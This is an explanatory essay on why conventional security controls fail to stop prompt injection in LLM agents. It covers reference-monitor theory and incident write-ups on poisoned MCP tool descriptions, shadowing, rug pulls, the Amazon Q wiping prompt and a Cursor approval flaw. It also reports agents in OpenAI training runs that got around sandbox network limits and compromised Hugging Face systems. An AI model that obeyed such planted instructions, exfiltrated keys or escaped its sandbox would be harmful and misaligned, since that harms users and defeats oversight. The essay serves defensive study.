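# Why security controls fail when the model's decisions do not depend on them

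## How a language model agent works and what security controls check

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer mail, write code, search the web and move files. They protect these agents mostly with controls from older software, such as digital signatures on configuration files, lists of approved tools and access permissions, and often add instructions that they keep secret from users. All of these protections can work as designed while the agent does what an attacker wants. Whether that happens depends on how text reaches the model, who wrote it, and what each control verifies.

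### One step of an agent

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. If the sequence so far is x₁, …, xₙ, the output is the probability distribution P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). Software generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from that distribution, appending it to the sequence and running the model again. The context window is the sequence the model reads before it answers. The host program is the code around the model that assembles this sequence and acts on the output.

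A model on its own can only produce text. To let it act, developers equip the host program with tools, meaning functions such as a mail search or a file upload. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for the company's Claude models, lays out the resulting cycle, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The host program joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the descriptions of the tools and the user's request into one sequence and passes it to the model.
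2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments.
3. The host program runs the function.
4. The host program adds the result to the sequence and goes back to step 2, until the model stops asking for tools.

Only step 2 involves the model. The rest is ordinary code, which can leave a text out of the sequence or block a call. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search, so two companies may share the work of the host program. For a developer's tool, the model receives the description and argument format the developer supplied and the results of calls, but not the tool's code, so it cannot inspect whether the tool works as described.

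OpenAI's documentation for Harmony, the format for its open-weight gpt-oss models, includes an example of an assembled sequence, which is a single string. One marker opens the system text, which gives the model's name and the date. Another opens the developer's message, which contains an instruction to answer in riddles, followed by definitions of two functions with a plain English comment on what each one does. The user's question about the weather in San Francisco comes next, and the string ends where the assistant's turn begins, for the model to continue.

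Markers of this sort are called role tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes them as carrying privilege: system text outranks user text, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as commands. But the tags are also tokens, in the same stream as everything else. A host program can keep outsiders from inserting a genuine tag, but it cannot make the model follow the ranking. The model learns to do that in training, and OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduces a dataset for this purpose.

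### A mail assistant and the text it reads

Suppose Alice has an assistant that can read her mail, calendar and meeting notes, search her files, and send them to people. She types, "Send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting."

The request is ordinary, but it does not name the document or give Bob's address, so the assistant has to look both up. In a plausible run, it makes five tool calls. It finds the last calendar event with Bob, opens the attached notes, searches Alice's files for the document the notes mention, finds Bob's address in earlier mail, and sends the file. When the model produces the last call, its context window holds everything the first four calls returned, along with what was there at the start.

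| Text in the context window | Who could have written it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's developer, or anyone able to edit its configuration |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the service that offers each tool |
| Alice's request | Alice, or the author of anything she pasted into it |
| Calendar event | The organizer, who may work elsewhere |
| Meeting notes | Everyone with permission to edit them |
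| Earlier mail | Anyone who knows Alice's address |
| File names and contents | Alice, her colleagues, or whoever sent her a file that she saved |
| The model's own earlier output | The model, after reading some or all of the above |

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes in its case study of a file assistant that an attacker can control file names as well as file contents. When a search returns a file name, the name enters the context window as text like any other.

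In a simpler example from the same paper, a user asks a similar assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant can fix the action and the recipient before it opens the calendar, so a malicious calendar entry can change only the body of the email. Alice's request does not allow this, because the assistant has to use notes that other people can edit to choose the file, and take the address from mail that other people sent. An assistant that let nothing in retrieved text affect its actions would be safe from the people who wrote that text, but it could not do what Alice asked.

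### Tools from outside servers

Most assistants get some of their tools from outside. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard that lets outside servers offer tools to AI applications. The host program connects to each server, requests its list of tools and merges the lists into one registry for the model (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture overview*). Each entry has a name, a format for the arguments, and a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it. MCP is widely used. The project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

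Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to change its list of tools over time. Host programs must treat annotations, which are optional properties describing a tool's behavior, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The host decides which servers to trust, and once it trusts a server, it also trusts whatever that server sends later. The rules also recommend that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. The protocol itself enforces none of these rules. The previous version, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves that work to application developers.

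MCP's identity checks are also weak. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) noted in *MCP-38*, a March catalog of threats, that MCP did not require cryptographic proof of a server's identity or the integrity of its content, so trust rested on a web address or file path. The July version tightened the login rules. But in September, Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, still described MCP as requiring no authentication by default, and cited an April scan that found 12,520 MCP services open to the public internet.

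### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in text that a model will be given as data, and the model obeys them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system in which the developer instructs the model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model does.

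A language model's context window holds both data and instructions, and mixing the two has caused security failures before. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterized queries cure this by sending the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database can never interpret them as instructions. Telephone networks had a similar weakness when control signals shared the line with callers' voices, because a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a new signaling system in the 1980s fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent cure, because a model doesn't handle data and instructions separately and only predicts the next token.

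The simplest attack on Alice's assistant is a calendar invitation. An attacker organizes a meeting and uses the event's description to tell any assistant that reads it to send certain files to a certain address. Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack with a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code, according to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog. The post attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to outside text, and a way to send data out. Users routinely create this combination by connecting several servers in one session, even if no single server offers all three. Alice's assistant needs all three to do what she asked. Underhill (2025), in *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, quotes OpenAI on nearly the same scenario, in which an email tricks an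 agent into forwarding tax documents to an attacker. Attackers can also plant such instructions in a tool's description, a variant known as tool poisoning.

Definitions of prompt injection differ on whether the injected text must contain an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes a third party who injects malicious instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues define it more broadly, as malicious data that manipulates the model into unintended actions, and they include attacks by the user. Suppose a participant edits the meeting notes to say, falsely, that Bob asked for the salary list. The edit contains no instruction, and an assistant that believes it and sends the list is following only Alice's instruction, exactly as she gave it. A defense that looks only for commands hidden in data would miss this attack.

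### What the controls verify

Conventional controls mostly establish five properties of the text and actions in this example. People often use the word "trusted" for all five, although they are distinct.

| Property | The question it settles | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Are these the same bytes that someone vouched for? | Has the tool description changed since Alice approved it? |
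| Authenticity | Did the named party really issue this? | Did this mail come from Bob's company? |
| Access control | May this person or program do this to this object? | May the assistant send files from this folder? |
| Provenance | Where did this come from, and who handled it? | Who last edited the meeting notes? |
| Confidentiality | Who is able to read this? | Can outsiders see the system prompt? |

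The basic tool for checking integrity is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns input of any length into a short digest. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the input produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. The download page for OpenAI's Harmony library lists a SHA-256 digest beside each file. A developer who downloads a file can recompute its digest and compare it with the listed one. A match means that the file is the one the listed digest was computed from, but it doesn't show whether the code is any good. An attacker who could replace both the file and the digest on the page would also produce a match.

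Digital signatures deal with that last weakness. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key sk secret and publishes the public key pk. The signer computes a signature σ = Sign(sk, m) for a message m, and anyone can run Verify(pk, m, σ), which returns accept or reject. Producing a signature that passes is infeasible without sk, so an accepted signature establishes that someone holding sk signed exactly these bytes. None of Verify's three inputs represents what the message means, whether it is true, or what will happen to a program that reads it.

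The host program must also connect the key to a person or company, since anybody can generate a key pair and call it Bob's. One way is pinning, where the host stores the expected public key in advance, say when Alice installs a tool, and rejects anything signed with another key. A host can also pin content by storing the digest of a tool description when Alice approves it. Because MCP servers may change their tools later, this pin helps by catching a description that turns malicious after approval. If the description was already malicious when Alice approved it, the host will keep accepting it because the digest still matches.

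Similarly, many mail systems sign outgoing messages on behalf of the sender's domain. A valid signature on a message from Bob's company is good evidence that the company's system sent it. But if Bob pasted in a paragraph from a web page, the signature also covers that paragraph and doesn't distinguish it from what Bob wrote.

Access control has a similar gap. MCP servers often return a handle, a string that refers to something stored on the server, such as a shopping basket, and the assistant passes the handle back in later calls. Kale warns that an attacker can use prompt injection to plant a handle that will work as a valid credential. Under the MCP rules, servers with user logins should check on every call whether the caller may use the handle, which stops an outsider who has stolen one. But if the planted handle refers to something else of Alice's and her assistant submits it, the check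 passes because Alice is entitled to use it. The server has no record of whether Alice or an attacker prompted the call. Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy.

In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project described a draft extension for transferring files that includes two of these controls. A file's description can include its SHA-256 digest, and the host program must get the user's approval before sending anything, or apply a preset policy when no user is present. The digest can show that the received file is the one that left Alice's storage, but not that it is the document Bob requested or that the recipient is Bob. The transfer cannot start until the approval step is complete, though that step need not verify anything about the file.

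The invitation with the planted sentence has a valid signature from the organizer's mail system, and its bytes did not change in transit. The calendar's records correctly name the organizer, and Alice's assistant has permission to read the event and to send her files. The system prompt is still secret. The host program then places the event's text in the context window, and the model computes its next tool call from the tokens there. Which of these security checks can change what the assistant does?

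## Why a control limits only the decisions that depend on it

Suppose Alice's assistant receives a calendar invitation containing the planted sentence in one run, and the same invitation from the same organizer without that sentence in another. Every check, from the mail signature to the assistant's permissions, gives the same result in both runs, so none of them can make the assistant refuse the transfer in the first run and carry on normally in the second. To stop the attack, a control must either give different results for the two invitations or forbid the transfer in both runs.

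Computer scientists worked out most of the theory behind this between 1972 and 1988, while studying how to share computers with users and programs they did not trust.

### Checking every access

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a US Air Force panel on how people with different security clearances could share one machine. The panel assumed that some users would be hostile and could run any program they liked. A barrier around the machine doesn't help against someone who already has an account, so the panel wanted a check on every reference that a program makes to other programs and data. The reference monitor is the component that performs this check. It works from a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, device or program, and the permitted operations in each cell. Anderson set three requirements:

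- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- The system invokes it on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The report shows how an existing Honeywell system failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. GCOS III did not qualify as the monitor itself, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze, and testers had already broken into it.

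A language model would make a worse monitor than GCOS III because it is much larger, nobody can test its behavior on every input, and the text it reads can change its decisions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore treats the model as untrusted and leaves enforcement to the code around it. *Kairos* (2026) also treats the model as untrusted, and isolates it together with the agent's tools, memory and processes as one unit. It assumes that this unit may attempt any operation and may mislead the monitor about an operation's purpose. No effect becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it.

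Anderson's second requirement is now known as complete mediation. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder stated it as a rule that the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. They drew two consequences that matter for agents: the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. A host program takes such a shortcut if it inspects a tool description only when Alice installs the tool.

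Complete mediation must also cover every route to the same effect. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, note that data can leave through email, a web request, a shell command or another agent, so checking only the email tool does not control whether data leaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a failure at OpenAI, during internal training and evaluation runs with some of the models' safeguards disabled. The sandboxes restricted direct network connections, but the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages that could make outside requests for them. The agents used it to get around the restrictions, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

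### The confused deputy

A system can check every access and still do the wrong thing. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the billing records.

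The access check correctly determined that the compiler was allowed to write to that directory. But the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular write. Hardy notes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra permission.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not supply one. Developers have since used the same idea to build capability tokens for agents.

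Alice's assistant has the same problem as the compiler, but it is harder to fix. A programmer can go through the compiler and specify whose authority each write should use. The assistant's next tool call is computed from the whole context window, including both Alice's request and the organizer's text. The host program can see that the assistant is trying to send a file, but it cannot reliably tell whose words led to the call.

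This difference is central to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection. David C argues that developers who treat prompt injection as another kind of code injection will expect a cure like parameterized queries, and may rely on defenses that only make attacks harder. He suggests viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, because detecting injections, training the model to prioritize instructions and marking data all impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

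He advises putting more effort into ordinary code that constrains actions, and less into keeping hostile text away from the model. He endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, Alice's assistant would lose the power to send her files as soon as it read an outsider's invitation. That would stop the attack, but also prevent the assistant from doing what Alice asked.

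David C's premise is about current models. A different architecture might keep instructions and data apart, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists provable separation as an open research problem. It also warns that separation alone would not be enough, because hostile data, such as the false meeting note about the salary list, can still corrupt the arguments of a tool call.

### A test for dependence

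Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, made precise the idea that one group's actions have no effect on what another group sees. They treated a system as a machine that moves from state to state as users issue commands. Let w be a sequence of commands from all users, and let P(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Let view(u, w) be what user u sees after w. Group G does not interfere with group H if, for every possible w and every user u in H,

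view(u, w) = view(u, P(w)).

Noninterference means that the users in H would see exactly the same thing if the users in G had never done anything. It is a claim about how pairs of runs compare, so nobody can establish it by watching a single run.

The same method works for security controls. Let v be the fact that a control checks, such as whether a signature is valid. Let r be everything else about the situation, including Alice's request and whatever text outsiders have supplied. Let A(v, r) be the set of tool calls that the host program could end up running. Now hold r fixed, change v, and compare

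A(valid, r) with A(invalid, r).

The control constrains only the calls that appear in one set and not the other, so if the sets are the same, it does not constrain the assistant in that situation.

A control must pass this dependence test to be useful, but passing is not enough. A signature check may pass because it blocks unsigned text, yet an attacker can still send text with a valid signature. As with the two invitations, a tester can look for this problem by keeping the control's result the same, replacing harmless text with hostile text, and seeing what else the assistant could now do. The control cannot stop any of those additional actions.

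Full noninterference between outsiders and the assistant's actions would be too strict a requirement. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) gives the example of an assistant that Alice has authorized to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who requests a meeting receives her calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference by doing its job. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also has every leak that the real agent has.

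Dongol's criterion depends on what the attacker gains, not on whether the model obeyed, so some of its verdicts may seem odd. If an email says "send your calendar" and the model obeys, the agent counts as secure, because the attacker could have learned the same thing from a genuine meeting request. If an email gets the model to include a password reset code, the agent counts as insecure, because no email would make the reference agent send it. The criterion applies only to agents that fix their plan before they read any untrusted text, which Alice's assistant cannot do.

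### Three places to put a control

Alice's host program can check a text before it enters the context window, mark the text inside the window, or check a tool call before running it. The table compares a signature requirement, a note of origin and a list of permitted recipients.

| Control | Someone has altered the text | The genuine publisher wrote hostile text | The model tries to send a file to a forbidden recipient |
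|---|---|---|---|
| Admission check on the signature | Keeps the text out | Lets the text in | No effect, unless the text behind the call failed the check |
| In-context label giving the origin | Leaves the text in, with a warning the model may heed | Leaves the text in, with an accurate label | May make the call less likely |
| Action check on the recipient | Does not detect it, but limits where files can go | Does not detect it, but limits where files can go | Blocks the call |

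An admission check can protect even a model that is easily swayed, because it keeps rejected text out of the model's input. For example, if the signature on a tool description fails and the host program drops the description, the model never processes its words. But the check covers only the channels to which developers apply it. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, describes a design that verifies every record in an agent's stored memory, and notes that an attacker could get around it by putting the same words in a fake tool result.

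The check also runs in ordinary code outside the model, so hostile text cannot make it accept a bad signature. This makes the result reliable, but a signature still shows only who vouched for the words, so the check does not protect the assistant from hostile text in general.

Zheng and Yang give an example in which every check runs outside the model. A gateway approves a payment to a merchant identified by an alias. Another component, which should translate the alias into the merchant's account number, substitutes the attacker's account and signs the result. The signature is valid, and the operation is still a permitted kind of payment. If the system issues its final permit after the substitution, the permit matches the attacker's account exactly. None of these checks depends on whether the account belongs to the merchant, so to catch the substitution, the verifier needs evidence of that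 from a trusted directory.

In-context labels work differently because the text enters the context window regardless of its label. If the host program marks the invitation as outside text that the model should treat only as information, the model may be less likely to follow the planted sentence, but the host program will still run the call if the model makes it. In Leong's design, the system prompt includes a notice that high-risk calls require a token. Leong calls this notice advisory because the model may ignore it, but the program that runs the tools separately verifies the token and refuses the call if there isn't one.

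Labeling text "verified" after a successful signature check can also strengthen an attack. A hostile description written by a genuine publisher passes the check, so the label is accurate, and a model that gives more weight to verified text will give more weight to the attack.

An action check can stop a forbidden transfer whether the cause was a planted sentence, a false meeting note or the model's own mistake. But it does not prevent misuse within the permitted range. If Bob is on the list of permitted recipients, the check does not stop the assistant from sending him the salary file. In Leong's tests of file deletion, no attack removed a file outside the folder that a token covered, but hostile instructions led to deletions inside it in 31 of 42 trials.

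How well an action check protects against misuse depends heavily on exactly what it verifies. Suppose Alice must approve each outgoing message, but the host program treats her approval as permission for the next send, whatever it contains. In Dongol's analysis, a hostile email can make the model send private data after Alice approves her reply and before the reply goes out. That outgoing message uses up the approval, so the host program then blocks Alice's reply. If the approval covers the exact contents, only the approved reply can go out. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data matched the reply.

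When a check takes effect also matters. Dongol considers an agent that reads an untrusted email, then reads a secret, and only then gives up its ability to send. A hostile email can trigger a send before that last step. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that it is enough to revoke every tool an injection could call no later than the first untrusted read, and never grant them back. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection produces a single call and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

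Alice needs her assistant to send something after it reads, so revoking its permission to send would block her task. Having her approve the exact file and address would suit the task better, but it relies on her noticing when one of them is wrong.

### Training a model to heed labels

Developers can train models to respect labels, and a well-trained model will follow a planted instruction less often when the host program marks it as outside text. One could therefore argue that the dependence test makes too strict a distinction. A model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost every sequence of tokens, so a label can almost never remove a call from A(v, r), even though it can make the call much less likely.

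This is a fair objection, so we need a version of the test that compares probabilities as well as sets. A label that reduces the chance of a harmful call from one in two to one in a thousand helps against accidents and against an attacker who gets only one try. But that chance also depends on r, and the attacker writes part of r. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time. An attacker can look for the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Attackers who learn from their failures should do better. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defenses against prompt injection and related attacks.

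Some models do hold up well. Leong ran an automated attacker against Claude Sonnet 5 for 900 queries without a success. But Anderson warned in 1972 that skilled testers' failure to break into a system does not prove that the system is secure.

Cryptography is also probabilistic, since an attacker might guess a signing key, but cryptographers can bound the attacker's chances. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss this as the "work factor", the effort needed to defeat a mechanism. For example, there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million per second would exhaust them in under half a second. Cryptographers can do a similar calculation for digital signatures, given standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Nobody has a comparable bound on how hard it is to find a wording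 that makes a model ignore a label. If researchers could prove that no feasible text raises the probability of a forbidden call above some negligible level, a label would be about as good as an action check for that call.

### Adding partial controls together

Even without such a bound, combining several imperfect controls can reduce risk. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and a trained model follows 10% of those that reach it, 1% succeed. David C recommends such controls, including marking outside text to make injection harder and logging tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an injection, so failed calls in the logs may give early warning.

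The arithmetic works only if each layer reduces the attack's chance of success. A valid signature on the hostile invitation leaves that chance unchanged, and so do ten valid signatures. Each 10% figure must also hold for attacks that have already passed the other layers. If the filter is a language model reading the same text, a wording that gets past one model may well get past the other. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites attacks that researchers optimized separately for a model and its guard and then used to bypass both. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege suggests a better arrangement, in which access requires two keys under separate control, so that no single deception is enough.

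Action checks combine more predictably. If one check permits a set of calls S and another permits T, only calls in both sets can run. Adding a check can block useful work, but it never permits a call that the existing checks blocked, as long as the code enforces all of them correctly.

Alice could reasonably combine a list of permitted recipients with an approval screen that shows the exact file. The planted sentence cannot add the attacker to the list, so the transfer fails even if Alice clicks "approve" without looking. The false meeting note is harder to stop because Bob is a permitted recipient and the assistant has an apparently good reason to send him the salary file. The list does not block that transfer, so the outcome depends on whether Alice reads the file name before she approves.

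## Incidents in which signed, approved or permitted components misled agents

Alice can catch the salary file only if her approval screen shows its name. In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* documented a screen that omitted such details. The user approved what looked like the addition of two numbers, and the agent sent the user's login keys to a malicious server. By August, three more cases had become public in which an approval, an official release or an access check let an attack through.

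Researchers staged three of the four attacks as demonstrations. Only the attack on Amazon's coding assistant involved an intruder and a product that real users had installed. Case reports of either kind can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs, because researchers publish the wording that worked, and nobody counts the attacks that failed or that victims never noticed. They also can't show whether another control would have stopped the attack, unless somebody repeats it with that control in place.

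### Poisoned tool descriptions

Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, ran its tests in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor asked for the user's consent and waited for an answer before it ran the tool. But the dialog showed only the tool's name and a simplified view of its arguments, and even the expanded view left out the stolen key.

A malicious MCP server provided a tool that added two numbers. Cursor gave the model the full tool description but did not show it to the user. The description contained instructions to read two files before using the tool, copy their contents into an extra argument, and not mention this to the user. One file held credentials for other MCP servers, and the other held an SSH key, which developers use to log in to remote machines. The model read both files and sent their contents to the server along with the numbers.

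Beurer-Kellner, one of the two researchers, built the test server and notes that the function itself was harmless. A reviewer who read only its code would have seen a correct addition function with one unused argument. The two published accounts differ on which SSH key the tool requests, which affects the damage. In Beurer-Kellner's account it is the public key, which is not secret, and in the company's it is the private key. In both, the tool also requests the credentials file.

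In another test, the researchers connected Cursor to both the malicious server and a trusted server with an email tool. This time the description of the addition tool gave a false technical reason for sending all mail to a different address. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the message to the attacker's address without needing to call the addition tool. The logged call to the trusted email tool looked ordinary except for the wrong address in its arguments. Invariant Labs calls this attack shadowing.

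*Jumping the line*, by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, explains why consent to tool calls comes too late to prevent this influence. MCP's rules call for the user's consent before a tool runs, but the host program puts the tool descriptions into the context window as soon as it connects to a server, so the model has read every description before a consent screen appears. To demonstrate this, the researchers wrote a tool description that referred to a made-up operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix actually opened the user's home directory to other accounts on the machine. The models and host programs they tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix to commands they ran through other tools.

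When the harm still requires a tool call, a user who sees the whole command can refuse it, so Trail of Bits goes too far in concluding that such descriptions bypass the consent rule completely. It argues more persuasively that people often ask an assistant for help with things they don't know well, which leaves them poorly equipped to notice a strange prefix in a command. Many coding tools also let users turn the confirmations off.

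A server can also become malicious after the user has approved it. An attacker can publish a useful tool, let people adopt it for a few weeks, and then replace its description with a hostile one. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. Some host programs asked for approval when the user installed a server but not when a description changed. If the new description shadows another tool, the malicious server may never appear in the user's log.

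Invariant Labs recommended that host programs show users the full descriptions and pin them by their hashes. Trail of Bits recommended an alert whenever a description changes, and other developers have since proposed that publishers sign their tool definitions. More than a year later, some products still allowed descriptions to change without a new approval. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) warned that in such cases the changed text goes live without review.

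Microsoft gives the example of a finance team that adds an outside server to check suppliers' bank details. The service's owner approves the server without a separate security review. Later the server's description changes, and when an analyst asks a routine question about one supplier, the agent attaches a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to its request. No single step looks wrong, because the agent reads the invoices with the analyst's permissions and sends the summary to an approved server. Microsoft advises companies to review a changed description as carefully as a changed system prompt.

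The finance case is a walk-through of a pattern, and Microsoft names no affected company. It mentions sightings of the technique in 2026 against a growing range of business agents, but gives no numbers. This is weak evidence that criminals use tool poisoning, and Microsoft sells the products it recommends as defenses. The evidence that the technique works is better, since Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits both published their tool descriptions and named products that followed them.

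### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension to the Visual Studio Code editor. In July 2025, Amazon released version 1.84.0, which contained a prompt for destroying the user's files. The release came through Amazon's official channel, so anyone who checked its source would have correctly concluded that it came from Amazon.

The intruder's change had also passed an earlier check. The source code is public on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, but GitHub accepts changes only from accounts or programs with write permission. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the intruder had a valid access token belonging to Amazon's build system. GitHub enforced the token's permissions correctly, but Amazon had given the token too many.

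AWS (2025) explains in a separate bulletin how the token leaked. Outsiders can propose a change to a public project by submitting a pull request, and Amazon's build service, CodeBuild, automatically ran the proposed code to test it. The token was in the build machine's memory during the test, so the proposed code could read it.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses GitHub's public event logs to trace what came next. On July 13 the intruder added the prompt to a file in the repository. Twenty minutes later, the intruder changed the packaging script to fetch this file only when building a release, so tests of ordinary builds would have missed the prompt. Amazon released version 1.84.0 four days later.

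404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* published part of the prompt. The prompt told the model that it was an agent with access to files and a command line, and that its goal was to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete cloud resources. The extension was supposed to pass this prompt to Amazon Q's command-line agent, with all tools trusted in advance and no requests for the user's confirmation. The attacker could therefore use the same release to deliver the hostile prompt and switch off the confirmation check, so the check fails Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor.

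The prompt never reached a model. AWS reports that Amazon distributed the code but that a syntax error kept it from executing. Amazon's more precise entry in a public vulnerability database, GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), says that the injected code ran when the extension started but that the error stopped it from calling the agent. *CodeBreach*, a later investigation by the security company Wiz, also concludes that the code ran on users' machines and failed because of a typo. The intruder told 404 Media that the defect was deliberate and that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater", as SC Media also reported. Nobody can confirm the motive. The incident shows that an official release can deliver a hostile prompt to users' machines, but it does not show whether the agent would have followed it.

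The Amazon incident also shows why vulnerability databases are a poor guide to how common such attacks are. On July 30 the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation of the flaw as "none" in the public record, although an intruder had used Amazon's own release to put code on users' machines.

Amazon revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0 about 31 hours after 1.84.0. When 404 Media published the story on July 23, AWS at first said only that someone had attempted "a potentially unapproved code modification". In the bulletin, Amazon now states that it distributed malicious code. It tells users to remove every copy of 1.84.0 and provides the release's SHA-256 digest to help find them.

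AWS also changed CodeBuild to make it harder for a build to read credentials from memory. Wiz tested the new protection in August and found that it had missed one process. The researchers first had to pass a filter meant to run builds only for approved contributors, whom it identified by GitHub account number. The filter accepted any number that contained an approved one. GitHub issues these numbers in sequence, so the researchers waited until a longer number containing a maintainer's was about to come up, then registered accounts until they got it. They then took control of the repository for AWS's main JavaScript library. AWS fixed the filter within 48 hours of their report and found no sign that anyone else had exploited it.

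A similar attack followed in 2026 on the Trivy extension, which scans code for vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026) records that a version on the OpenVSX marketplace contained code to make a local AI agent collect and send out sensitive information. According to GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), the extension tried to run several AI tools with a prompt to do this, and the attackers refined the prompt in a later version. Unlike the Amazon attack, which relied on one company's agent, this code could use any supported agent the victim had installed.

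### Cursor's approval of a name

A software project can include a configuration file that lists the MCP servers it uses. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server and any arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name and accepted any later change to the command or its arguments without asking again.

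The check worked as written, testing whether the user had already approved an entry with that name. The dependence test exposes the problem because the check gives the same result when a tester keeps the name but replaces a harmless command with a hostile one.

Cursor itself ran the command whenever the user opened the project, so the attack worked without the model reading anything. The flaw was in the host program, the ordinary code that is supposed to constrain the model, and it would have been just as serious with a model that never followed planted instructions.

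In the researchers' demonstration, an attacker added a harmless entry to a shared project and waited for a colleague to approve it. The attacker then replaced the entry's command with one that gave remote control of the colleague's computer. The new command ran silently each time the colleague opened the project. MITRE's official record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), notes that the attacker needs permission to change the shared project or some way to write files on the victim's machine. This rules out most strangers, but not a dishonest colleague or someone who has stolen a colleague's account.

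Researchers at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released a corrected version on July 29. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so the researchers tested the new version themselves. They found that any change to an entry, even one extra space, now triggered a new approval request.

Requiring approval of the exact command can still fail in other ways. SecurityWeek reported a related flaw in Cursor, which did not ask for approval when its agent created a new MCP configuration file. A prompt injection could make the agent write a hostile entry, which Cursor would run. In November 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) described crafted installation links that could bypass Cursor's usual warnings and hide the command from a user who accepted the server. Approval protects the user only if Cursor asks every time, shows the whole command, and runs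 the command it showed.

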